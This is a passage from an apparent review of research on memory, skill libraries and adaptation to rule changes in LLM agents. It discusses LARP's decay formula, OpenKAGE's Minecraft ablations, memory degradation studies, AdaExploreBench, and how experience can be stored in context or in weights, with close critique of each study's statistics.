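LARP's semantic memory holds the game's rules and background facts, partly in an external database and partly as symbolic statements. Its episodic memory stores events in a vector database and retrieves them by similarity of meaning. Its procedural memory is a set of functions the character can call. The public functions are basic actions, and the personal ones are routines the character has learned.

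In LARP, a smaller working memory holds current observations and anything recalled from the long-term stores. When working memory reaches a certain length, a reflection step filters out useless memories and moves the rest into long-term memory, sending ordinary sentences to the episodic store and symbolic statements to the semantic store. LARP produces the symbolic statements by translating sentences into a logic language for facts and a probabilistic language for uncertain matters.

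Recall begins with questions that the model asks itself about what the character sees, its personality and its past. Imagine a guard who sees a stranger at the gate after dark. The model might ask, "Who may enter at night?" and "Have I met this person?" LARP searches for answers in three ways:

- It turns a question into a logic query and applies the stored rules and facts.
- It compares the question with the questions in stored question-and-answer pairs.
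- It extracts keywords and looks for matching memories in ordinary language.

It repeats the process until it has an answer. Combining the methods makes sense because a logic query can establish that only residents may enter and that the stranger is not one, while a similarity search can turn up a half-related meeting from last week. But a mistranslated rule would make the logic search return a precise but wrong answer.

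The recalled material then passes through a series of decision units. A language model chooses their order. One unit might estimate the character's emotions, another work out what a player intends, and another format the output. Each unit reads working memory and writes its result back, so a new observation can affect a decision while it is still being made. The output is either dialogue or a task.

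Given a task, LARP breaks it into ordered subtasks and searches the personal and public functions for each one. If the character already has a suitable personal function, LARP runs it immediately. Otherwise, a specially trained model writes new code from the available actions and the contents of working memory. LARP runs the code and, if it passes verification, stores it with the task as a new personal function. If it fails, a reflection unit writes another version. This process closely follows Voyager, but Yan and colleagues also propose training the code-writing model on successful code, which would store some of the learning in the model's weights.

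Some of LARP's features could hinder adaptation. It lets prior knowledge alter recalled events, in imitation of human memory. It also rejects or rewrites decisions that conflict with the character's personality or the game's world, which helps keep a medieval guard from talking about computers. After a rule change, though, a correct new belief may conflict with what the agent has stored about the world.

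### The decay formula

LARP also imitates forgetting. It gives each memory a value

σ = αλN(1 + βt)^(−ψ)

where λ is the memory's importance, N is the number of times the character has retrieved it, and t is the time since the last retrieval. The exponent ψ sets how fast a particular character forgets, and α and β scale importance and time. Take α = 1, λ = 0.8, N = 3, β = 1 and ψ = 0.5. Immediately after a retrieval, t = 0 and

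σ = 1 × 0.8 × 3 × 1 = 2.4

At t = 8, the bracket is 9, and 9 to the power −0.5 is one third, so σ has dropped to 0.8.

Yan and colleagues describe σ as the probability of forgetting a memory, but it behaves like the memory's strength. It rises with importance and use and falls with time, whereas a probability of forgetting should do the opposite. As written, σ also cannot be a probability, because it can exceed 1.

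A more practical problem is that a memory the character has never retrieved has no strength, however important it is, because σ is zero when N is zero. If the system used σ to rank or filter memories, it might never retrieve new ones, and their N would stay at zero. Counting the initial storage as a retrieval would fix this.

Even with that fix, the formula suits a stable world better than a changing one, because past use is a reasonable guide to future usefulness only while the rules stay the same. Suppose a character has retrieved "the yellow key opens the door" 20 times and "the blue key opens the door" once, and both memories have an importance of 0.8. With the other values as before, the old memory starts at 16 and the new one at 0.8. The old memory would take 399 units of time to fall to 0.8, even if the character never retrieved it again.

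Without experiments, nobody can say how much these problems would matter in practice. The LARP paper acknowledges that distortions may accumulate unpredictably from one unit to the next, and that the system still needs an evaluation framework. An untested design can show that a set of mechanisms fits together and let readers find faults like the ones above, but it cannot show that an agent with all these parts would do better than the same model with a plain log of recent events.

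### Removing the parts

An ablation tests a system with part of it removed, and in many recent ablations, systems performed better with memory. In *BrainMem* (2026), a study of household tasks for robots, adding working, episodic and semantic memory raised the success rate from 64% to 76%. In *Skill-Pro* (2026), the system's score fell from 0.606 to 0.388 without its skills. In *From Memory to Skills* (2026), removing the step that turns experience into reusable skills lowered the success rate by 6.15 to 11.54 percentage points, depending on the domain.

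These results probably overstate how much each part would add to another agent. Researchers usually tune a system with all its parts in place, so removing one leaves an untuned system. Studies that add parts to a range of models and games report more mixed results. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models across 12 video games and found that extra steps such as reflection and planning helped proprietary models but brought only limited gains for open ones. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) found that memory was especially valuable in the number puzzle 2048, while a symbolic description of the board was more useful in the box-pushing game Sokoban. In *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026), adding a memory module to a simple data-research agent often made its performance less stable.

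*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test for open worlds. It ran groups of three agents in Minecraft for 30 game days, each in its own copy of the same world. Each agent keeps a private memory layer of its own events and places, and shares an experience layer of general lessons and skills with its group. Every two days, the system merges the written lessons into a shared graph of linked concepts. The main control was a planner with the same model but no lasting memory, reflection or skills.

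With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 24 of 30 OpenKAGE agents made diamond tools, compared with 16 of the planner-only agents. Six OpenKAGE agents also obtained obsidian, a harder milestone that no planner-only agent reached. In the researchers' version of Voyager, only 1 of 30 agents made diamond tools, and agents died an average of 229 times each, compared with 28 for the planner-only agents. A modern model with only a planner may do better than Voyager's full architecture. But the comparison is only suggestive, because a rival group reimplemented Voyager and its version differed from the original.

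The full system reduced deaths on all four models tested, and some agents obtained obsidian on each. But on hy4-preview, 13 of 30 agents with memory made diamond tools, compared with 29 without it. On Kimi K3, 10 agents with memory made them, compared with 15 without it. The memory system also processed about 4.2 times as much text as the planner, so the comparison did not give them equal budgets.

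Yuan and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and ten runs per version.

| Version | Deaths per agent | Diamond tools (of 30) | Obsidian (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 16.2 | 24 | 6 |
| No sharing | 17.4 | 21 | 2 |
| Sharing without merging lessons | 17.6 | 14 | 0 |
| No graph retrieval | 15.6 | 12 | 0 |
| No private memory layer | 11.6 | 19 | 0 |
| No experience layer | 14.5 | 15 | 0 |
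| Planner only | 27.9 | 16 | 0 |

Agents without the private memory layer died least, but none of them obtained obsidian. They may have been safer partly because they progressed less, since collecting obsidian means working near lava. In an open world, the experimenter has to decide whether survival or progress matters more, and this ablation counts for or against memory depending on that choice.

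The obsidian column is weaker evidence than it looks. Agents in a group share what they learn, so counting runs is fairer than counting agents, and the full system obtained obsidian in 4 of its 10 runs. If two versions were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as four runs to none would occur about 9% of the time. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the ablations do not establish which component matters.

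They also gave the shared knowledge from one group to a new group running a weaker model. Seven of its nine agents found diamonds, compared with three of nine that started without the knowledge, and average deaths fell from 25.7 to 19.7. Showing that experience is useful requires this kind of comparison with fresh agents, but each group had only three runs. The experiments also used a single Minecraft world, so it is unclear how well the knowledge would carry over to a different map.

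### When stored experience does harm

A memory's quality depends partly on the experience behind it. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) stored the same five earlier runs of a task both as workflow memory, a cleaned-up record of the steps, and as a skill, a short written guide to what to do and check. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59% of the time with no stored experience. Skills from five successful runs raised this to 75%, but workflow memory from the same runs lowered it to 45%. The researchers found that workflow memory often kept irrelevant exploration and failed branches along with the useful steps.

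Skills written from five failed runs did worse than no stored experience in all six combinations of agent and benchmark. When one of the five runs had succeeded, skills did better in all six, though in one case by less than a percentage point. An agent in an unfamiliar world may fail many times before it succeeds, so it may do better to wait for a success before writing a skill.

Skills that agents write for themselves can also lower their performance. In *SkillsBench* (2026), such skills lowered the success rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points, while skills selected by people raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The agents wrote these skills from what they already knew, before attempting the tasks, so the result doesn't show how well they learn from experience. On the financial tasks in *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), human-curated skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528, while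 skills the agents wrote left it almost unchanged at 0.371.

A good skill is also no use if the agent cannot find it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) separates the quality of skills from the problem of finding them by running each task with no skills, with skills chosen by a person, and with a library that the harness must search. The gap between the last two conditions measures what is lost in the search. Jiang and colleagues found that as a library grew from 5 skills to 100, the intended skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those agents used. Task success stayed fairly stable, however, because related skills often helped and the intended one did not guarantee success.

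Even accurate memories can deteriorate when a model keeps rewriting them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI family, including 19 that it solved perfectly without memory. The model turned the correct solutions into written lessons and updated them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of those 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

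The 19 puzzles probably exaggerate the decline, since they were chosen for a perfect score, which could not improve. On a broader set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates. The loss is still large, and it is hard to attribute to bad experience because every solution was correct.

The researchers also tried restricting the updates. Accuracy was 43.2% with ordinary rewriting, 50.0% when the model could only add lessons, and 70.0% when it also could not see its earlier lessons while writing new ones. Keeping the raw examples gave 76.6%. Rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, so that advice about putting an object somewhere interferes with a task that requires cleaning it first. In a simulated online shop, one stored workflow kept agents clicking "Next" instead of buying, and deleting it raised their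 success rate.

Stronger models had the same problem when they managed their own memories. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 78% without memory, peaked at 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% and then to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 also fell from its peak, but its final 48% was still above its 40% without memory. Some decline from a peak is expected because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, but that does not explain why two of the four models finished ten points below their scores without memory.

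OpenKAGE's results seem to suggest the opposite, since its agents did worse when they shared lessons without merging them, though this evidence comes from only ten runs per version. The two systems also merge lessons differently, as OpenKAGE tries to preserve the conditions for using each lesson and never rewrites code that another agent has shared. Raw records cannot be a complete solution either, because they keep growing. In *SkillOS* (2026), a model trained specifically to manage skills outperformed both an agent with no memory and several existing memory methods. The harm may therefore come from how current models edit their memories by default, which training could change.

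An agent can also retrieve the right memory and ignore it. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the correct, latest value was among the retrieved memories in 55 test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval barely changed this. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tries to address the problem with a second agent that maintains a bank of memories and decides when to remind the first. This improved results in all three customer-service domains tested. Reminders without the maintained bank helped in some domains but worsened results in the airline domain.

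*When Does Memory Help?* also corrupted some stored records with out-of-date information. This clearly harmed one memory system, a hybrid design, but the effects on the others were weaker or inconclusive. A rule change would also make stored records out of date, but Minecraft, Terminal-Bench and the ARC-AGI puzzles keep their rules fixed, so ablations in them cannot show whether an agent would notice that its memories were out of date.

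## Controlled tests with hidden or changing rules

To cope with a rule change, an agent has to gather evidence (in the room with the yellow and blue keys, by trying them), infer the rule from it, and notice after the change that the evidence is out of date. A low score doesn't show which of these the agent failed to do.

Tests with hidden but fixed rules do not measure how agents handle outdated evidence. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses newly written text games with odd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and working hard does not. Agents could learn such rules from experience but struggled to turn them into effective strategies. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layouts changed between episodes while the rules stayed the same, and agents sometimes learned more slowly in these games. So an agent that does worse in a changed world may be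 struggling with unfamiliar surroundings rather than relying on an outdated rule.

### Probing while the rule changes

In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang and colleagues tested all three abilities together. Each of the 256 episodes gives the agent a job in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. A case consists of eight numbers, only three of which matter, and the agent responds with one of four actions, from mild to strong. It answers 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, it can choose to make up as many as 16 cases of its own, without penalty, and see what all four actions would earn on each.

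The prompt describes four families of rules but does not identify the one in force:

- In an additive rule, the three relevant numbers form a weighted sum, so a high value on one can make up for a low value on another.
- In a conjunctive rule, all the conditions matter and the weakest one decides.
- In a disjunctive rule, any one condition can be enough and the strongest one decides.
- In a lexicographic rule, the numbers have an order of priority and the first decisive one settles the matter.

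After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without notice, though the prompt includes a warning that it may change between batches and that a sharp fall in payoffs may be a sign of this. A new number replaces one of the three that mattered, and the effect of another reverses, but the family stays the same.

After each batch, the harness also removes the cases and the agent's choices from the record, leaving only the payoffs and the agent's own probes. The agent can see that case 17 earned 0.59, but not what the case was or what the agent chose. This masking forces the agent to learn by probing, which the researchers wanted to study, but it is an added handicap because an ordinary harness would keep at least some of that history.

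The main score is calibrated accuracy. For each case, the researchers place the payoff of the chosen action on a scale from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best. If *p* is the agent's average on this scale and *b* is the average for random choices, then

calibrated accuracy = (*p* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

Random play therefore scores zero, and perfect play scores 100%.

In one manufacturing episode that shows how an agent can go wrong, GPT-6 Sol plays a planning supervisor who can keep the current production sequence, resequence the line, authorise overtime or reroute the work. At first, more remaining labour hours, a longer expected machine recovery and falling throughput on the line each call for stronger action. When asked before the rule changed, GPT-6 Sol correctly named all three factors and the direction of each.

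After the seventh batch, forecast machine downtime replaces expected recovery time in the rule, and the effect of throughput reverses, so rising throughput calls for stronger action. GPT-6 Sol's next set of probes included two that differed only in throughput, which fell slightly in one and rose slightly in the other. The payoff for overtime was −0.08 with falling throughput and 0.12 with rising throughput, while the payoff for resequencing, a milder action, dropped from 0.67 to 0.51. Under the old rule, the payoff for overtime should have dropped and the payoff for resequencing should have risen.

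The next batch included a case with sharply falling throughput. GPT-6 Sol rerouted the work, which made sense under the old rule but was now the worst choice.

| Action | Payoff | Place on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the sequence | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Resequence the line | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Authorise overtime | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Reroute the work | −0.33 | 0.00 |

Random choices would average 0.40 here. On this case alone, calibrated accuracy would be 28% for keeping the sequence and −66% for rerouting. At the end of the episode, GPT-6 Sol correctly reported the new factor but still gave the old direction for throughput. It had acquired the right evidence before any bad payoff indicated a change, but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

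The researchers chose this episode to illustrate a common error, so it does not show how often agents fail this way. To measure that, they ran all eight models on the default test and seven of them on three variants. In the first variant, the rule never changes; in the second, past cases and choices stay visible; and in the third, the agent must send a minimum number of probes before every batch. The table gives calibrated accuracy in percent.

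| Model | Default | No change | Evidence supplied | Forced probing | Distinct probes (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | not run | not run | not run | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 | 23 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 22.0 | 13 |
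| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 28.2 | 14.3 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues report that removing the change raised scores by 6.2 points on average, supplying evidence raised them by 9.4, and forcing probes lowered them by 2.0. These averages exclude Qwen3.5-9B. With all seven models included, the gains are 5.3 and 10.3 points, and the drop is 1.4, which could easily be due to chance.

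The variant without a rule change shows how much the change lowers scores, and the effect depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost about 15 points, while the weakest models lost almost nothing because they had learned too little for the change to matter. GPT-6 Sol also scored nearly the same in both variants, but it sent 99 distinct probes when the rule changed, compared with only 57 when the rule stayed fixed. The extra probing may have partly offset the effect of the change.

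The evidence variant is harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that agents reason well from evidence and that their main weakness is in acquiring it. If so, agents given more evidence should also have described the rule better, but they did not. Averaged over the seven models, the score for naming the relevant factors was about 60% with and without the supplied evidence, and the score for identifying what had changed fell from 23% to 21% with it. GPT-6 Luna gained 16 points of calibrated accuracy, but its score for identifying changes stayed at 10%. One explanation is that agents matched new cases to similar old ones and copied whatever had worked, which can earn points without working out the rule.

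Some of the gain also comes from removing the handicap. The evidence column is probably a more realistic measure of how agents do with an ordinary record of their own actions, and in that column DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash overtakes GPT-6 Sol.

Supplied evidence can also mislead a model. Qwen3.8-27B, the only model that did worse with it, went from 42 distinct probes per episode to 17 and almost stopped repeating old ones. Half of the record then described a rule that no longer applied, and the model had little other evidence to check it against.

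To test whether agents explore too little, the researchers forced them to probe more. The seven models averaged 63 distinct probes per episode, up from 43, but did no better. The researchers suspect that agents choose uninformative probes, though they did not measure probe quality directly. More probing did help agents identify what had changed (26%, up from 23%). Qwen3.8-27B improved from 26% to 39% on this measure, but its calibrated accuracy rose by only one point. So at least some of the extra evidence was useful, but the agents failed to act on it.

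### After the change

Section 2 described drop and recovery as measures of adaptation. For the six models that clearly outperformed random play, calibrated accuracy dropped by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, all six were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

On average, agents had six batches before the change and six after it. In the second six, they did not regain the level they had reached from nothing in the first six, even though they started with one factor still correct and plenty of practice at the task. The old knowledge may have interfered, or the growing record may have made reasoning harder. The experiment did not include a fresh agent started at the change, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

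Payoffs in this test have no randomness, so an agent can detect a change by repeating an old probe. If the payoff differs, the rule has changed. If it matches, the rule may still have changed in a way that doesn't affect that case. Repeating a probe carries no penalty, yet GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one old probe per episode, and in 66% of its episodes it described the rule in exactly the same way before and after the change. Across all eight models, the descriptions were identical in 36% of episodes. Each model tended to identify the change better in episodes where it repeated more old probes. But Gemini 3.8 Flash identified changes better than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, even though it repeated fewer old probes per episode (10 versus 16).

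Agents recovered 33.5% of the components of replaced factors but only 10.8% of reversed effects. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, since a reversal counts only if the agent gives the right direction both before and after the change. But scoring can't be the whole explanation for the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which recovered 73.6% of replacement components and 27.7% of reversals. If it had been equally good at each half of a reversal, and the halves were independent, it would have recovered about 54% of reversals.

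Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to agents holding on to what they learned earlier, but the model's prior beliefs could also explain it. The researchers gave each factor its ordinary meaning at the start of an episode, so the original direction usually agrees with common sense. Most people would also expect falling throughput to call for stronger action. A reversal therefore contradicts both what the agent learned in the episode and what the model believed before it began. In *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent that relied on such prior beliefs was competent where the environment mostly agreed with them but helpless where a single hidden rule contradicted them. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by starting some episodes with the unusual direction and then reversing it to the ordinary one.

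The results have other limits. People judged whether the scenarios were plausible, but nobody measured how well people do at the task, so it is hard to say how bad 67% is. The tests did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model in the comparison, was not tested on the three variants, so the variants explain only the other models' failures.

### Correcting old notes

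In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on a different kind of task. They built 18 simulated applications, such as a railway booking system and a hospital scheduler, and gave agents series of 16 to 32 tasks in each. The agents had to discover each application's structure and rules, and could save what they learned. At 26 points across the applications, something changed without notice. Each agent also completed the same series with its saved experience erased after every task, providing the control without memory recommended in section 2.

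Both models scored much higher with saved experience. GPT-6 Astra averaged 77.5 out of 100 with it and 25.9 without it, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 75.0 and 21.9. Limits on tool use made it impractical to rediscover everything each time, so the size of the gap depends partly on how tight those limits were. On the first task affected by a change, GPT-6 Astra averaged 42.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 46.8. These tasks may have been harder than average, but strong models also seem to do worse when their saved knowledge is out of date.

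The researchers had GPT-6 Astra grade the agent's saved notes after every task against a private list of what was currently true, because a task score doesn't show whether the agent corrected them. For example, if a delivery folder moves while the delivery policy stays the same, the agent may find the new folder and finish the task but leave the old path in its notes. Or it may rewrite the whole entry and lose the policy.

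In 487 cases, an agent had recorded the old facts correctly before the change. After the first affected task, its notes contained 21% of the new facts on average, and after the fourth, 65%. The notes retained 88 to 91% of the facts that were still true throughout. The agents' main error was therefore leaving outdated facts in place, and they rarely lost correct ones while making updates.

Some of the new facts only appeared in later tasks, so the 21% does not purely reflect a failure to notice them. The figure after four tasks is fairer, but about a third of the new facts were still missing at that point. Greater effort also did not reliably lead to better notes. GPT-5.5 used more rounds of tool calls on the first affected task than on the tasks before it, but made slightly fewer attempts to write notes.

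One response is to build the checking into the harness. The agent in *EvoBelief* keeps explicit rules about its world, runs experiments to test them and discards those that fail. In one run, an experiment supported the rule that a door opens if the agent toggles it while holding the blue key. Later in the same episode, the rule failed because it ignored whether the door was already open, and the agent discarded it within three decisions. In a test with an unannounced rule change, this agent performed about as well as a comparison agent in the first episodes after the change. Its lead was largest later, once it had confirmed a new rule. The harness therefore helped the agent replace the old rule but did not prevent the initial drop in performance.

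The researchers also tried letting the agent act on a rule after a single supporting observation instead of waiting for independent confirmation. This made little difference, probably because the outcomes they tested were not random. When outcomes are partly random, an agent that discards a rule after one failure would lose many good rules.

### A grid game with several stressors

Noise is one of four stressors in the grid game that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, gave to five models. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, and it sees only the five-by-five area around it. The stressors are:

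- **Hidden structure.** Certain tiles turn into a key, a hazard or an empty space according to a rule that the prompt does not reveal. When the agent's energy is high, for example, such a tile yields a key half the time. Other tiles stay unresolved until the agent pays energy to measure them.
- **A changing environment.** Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and the agent jumps to another place every 50 steps.
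- **Noise.** The agent misreads up to 20% of tiles, and up to 10% of its moves fail.
- **Changes in the agent itself.** Every 100 steps, its moves may become less reliable or its sensing more expensive.

The agent gets some notice of the changes, since its prompt includes a warning that the environment can shift and the event log it reads records when it does. Each model played 50 games on each grid size with all the stressors active.

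| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 | All 150 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B (without thinking) | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the rankings are unstable, since Gemini 3 Pro leads on the smallest and largest grids and Gemini 3 Flash on the middle one. They take this to suggest that different strategies suit different kinds of uncertainty. But the standard error of a success rate near 50% over 50 games is about 7 points, and about 10 for the difference between two such rates. The largest reversal, Gemini 3 Flash's 14-point lead on the 8×8 grid, is only one and a half standard errors. The top three models on the 6×6 grid are within one game of each other.

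Pooling the three grid sizes gives a more reliable comparison. GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models each won about 40% of their games, GPT-5 mini is probably somewhat worse, and Qwen3 won one game out of 150. The instability across sizes could be real, but 50 games per size are too few to establish it.

The researchers also switched off all the stressors and varied one at a time, with five games per setting. They found that moderate noise improved the results of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and they relate this to earlier work in which noise helped neural networks adapt. With five games, a success rate can only be a multiple of 20%, and its standard error is about 22 points when the true rate is near 50%. A model that wins half its games on average would score 20% or below, or 80% or above, in more than a third of such settings. Samples this small would be expected to produce curves that rise and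 fall even if noise had no effect.

Timing is another problem, because the agent's own abilities don't change until step 100, and a typical successful game ended before then. Among the four models that won regularly, the longest average for successful games was 85 steps, by GPT-5.2 on the largest grid. The only higher figure was 110 steps, from Qwen3's single win. On the 6×6 grid, a typical successful game ended before even the first jump at step 50. The game therefore tests how agents handle partial observation and noise more than how they handle changes in themselves.

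The main results also lack games with the stressors switched off, so they do not measure how much the stressors reduced performance. The researchers interpret GPT-5 mini's low step counts as a sign that it had inferred a hidden goal of efficiency. But these counts cover only the games it won, and they would also be low if it won mainly on easy maps.

### Announced changes, unannounced changes and outright failures

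In most of these tests, the agent has to infer a change from poor results or odd observations. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether agents can find another solution when they are told outright that a function is unavailable. Agents answered 830 questions about databases by searching a library of 4,450 functions and calling the ones they needed. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. In the failure condition, the first correct function the agent tried returned a message that the function was unavailable and that the agent should try a different one.

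One question was which employees report to Shelley and what they earn. A single function returns the answer. When that function failed, the agent, running Qwen 2.5, tried a second one but found that it required Shelley's employee number. The agent searched again, found a third function that looks up employees by first name, and passed the result to the second.

Agents often did not manage this. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% without failures to 38.4% with them, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 71.4% to 41.1%. All five models in the main comparison lost between 19 and 30 percentage points. The agents could hardly have missed the failure, because the message stated it, but in 53 to 66% of the failed attempts their searches never returned the right function. When the prompt listed only the three necessary functions, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy.

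The drop probably overstates how hard it is for agents to change plans. An agent can succeed by either route when nothing fails, but when a function fails it has to find the remaining route, which may have been hard to find from the start. A better comparison would include fresh agents whose library never contained the disabled function. The models are also old, and the study did not systematically test models that reason at length, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

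The researchers also gave agents problems with no solution. Llama 3.3 often gave up before its turns ran out, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. These problems are more relevant to open worlds than the benchmark's ordinary questions, because an agent in an open world has no guarantee that there is another way to reach its goal.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) makes the most useful comparison because it tests the same changes with and without an announcement. The researchers took command-line tasks that an agent could solve and broke an assumption that its solution relied on. For instance, if a solution saved its output in a certain folder, they might make that folder read-only. The instructions and the grading stayed the same. They kept a change only if it made the original solution fail and GPT-5.5 could still solve the task at least once.

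On 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. When the researchers stated the change in the instructions, without advising the agent how to respond, the models recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average, and between 59% and 82% individually. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change, and a smaller part from having to work around it.

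However, "discover" covers two steps, noticing that something is different and diagnosing the cause. A language model read the records of the runs and judged how far each agent got. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both noticed a difference in about 80% of runs. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5% of runs and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok. Grok was worse at reasoning from what it saw, and it solved 35.5% of the changed tasks, compared with 74.5% for GPT-5.5.

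The table lists the loss under each kind of change. The losses are on different scales and come from different models, so only the two rows on command-line tasks are directly comparable.

| Kind of change | Task | What the agent knows | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright failure | Function library | Which function failed | 19 to 30 points |
| Announced change | Command line | Exactly what changed | About 28% of the unannounced loss |
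| Unannounced, from the start | Command line | Nothing in advance | 30.7 points on average |
| Unannounced, during the run | Hidden decision rules | That a change is possible | 26.9 points at first, 6.9 to 19.2 by the end |

Agents seem to notice a change more easily when the environment signals it clearly. An agent that writes to a read-only folder gets an error at once, but one that relies on an effect that has since been reversed gets only a lower payoff, which might also come from a difficult case or a rule it never quite understood. This may be why most agents recognised the changes on the command line, while agents in *AdaExploreBench* often described the rule as if it had not changed.

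The changes in the command-line tasks were also present from the start, so they contradicted habits from the model's training rather than anything the agent had learned during the run. No test here compares announced and unannounced changes partway through a run, after the agent has built up notes. *AdaExploreBench* could provide this comparison with little extra work if the harness notified some agents when the rule had changed.

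The command-line results are nevertheless some of the best evidence so far that success in defined settings does not carry over, because the instructions and grading stayed the same and the researchers set out to break only one assumption about the environment. GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 scored almost the same on the original tasks, at 94.5% and 92.7%, but scored 61.9% and 74.7% on the changed ones. Somebody choosing between them by their original scores could not have foreseen this gap.

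Training can also reduce this weakness. After Singh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ordinary command-line tasks, it solved 56.9% of the original test tasks and 11.1% of the changed ones. When they replaced half of the training tasks with altered versions of the other half, it solved 59.8% of the original test tasks and 29.5% of the changed ones. The test tasks were new to the model, but the same automated method had produced the changes in the training and test tasks, so it is unclear how much this training would help with other kinds of changes.

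## Comparisons of ways to learn during a run

Singh and colleagues trained their model before testing it. An agent can also learn during the run, which researchers call test-time learning. To use its experience later, the agent has to store it either in text that the model will read again or in the model's weights. These two methods have different drawbacks and fail in different ways.

### Where experience can be kept

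| Place | What happens after a step | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | The harness adds the step to the prompt | Grows with every step | The context window fills up, or a weak model breaks down on the long text |
| Sliding window | The harness adds the step and drops the oldest one | Constant | The agent loses everything older than the window |
| Searchable store | The harness saves the step and later retrieves similar ones | Roughly constant, plus the search | The search misses a relevant step or loses the order of events |
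| Learned memory tokens | The model compresses the step into a fixed set of vectors | Constant | Compression loses detail, and the model may not act well on what remains |
| Weights, by fine-tuning | Training makes the model more likely to repeat stored outputs | Training, but no extra text to read | The model forgets older abilities and copies its own mistakes |
| Weights, by reinforcement learning | Training favours actions that earned more reward | Training and many attempts | Rewards are too rare to learn from |

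*AgentOdyssey* covers all six approaches. Zhang and colleagues gave most of their sliding-window agents the last five steps, and their searchable store returns the five entries most similar to the current situation. In MEM1, a variant of the fixed-size approach, the model rewrites a short memory at each step instead of keeping the latest steps unchanged.

A language model represents text internally as vectors, and some systems reserve a set of these vectors, called learned memory tokens, for past experience. People cannot read these tokens. The two systems of this kind in the comparison, MemoryLLM and M+, never produced a valid action in 500 steps. They run only on two older Llama models with 8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence against learned memory tokens in general.

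To change the weights cheaply, researchers often leave the original model alone and train a small addition to it, called a LoRA adapter. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

W + (α / *r*)BA

where training changes only the narrow matrices A and B. The rank *r* sets how narrow they are, and α scales their effect. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and a rank of 16, A and B together have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

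Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can both train such an adapter, but the same event can affect it differently under each method. Suppose an agent tries a locked door ten times. Fine-tuning on the agent's own record makes an eleventh try more likely, because it trains the agent to repeat whatever it did. Reinforcement learning should make another try less likely if some other action earned more reward. Reinforcement learning usually requires many attempts, though, and in a world without resets an agent cannot retry the same moment. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by running 16 copies of the world in parallel.

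### The cost of full context

The text in a full context grows only linearly, but the model reads all of it again at every step. Suppose each step adds 400 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Over 500 steps, the model reads

400 × (1 + 2 + … + 500) = 400 × 500 × 501 / 2 ≈ 50 million tokens

With a window of 20 steps, the agent reads at most 20 × 400 = 8,000 tokens at a time, or about 4 million in total. Doubling the length of the run doubles the total for the window but quadruples it for full context, to about 200 million tokens.

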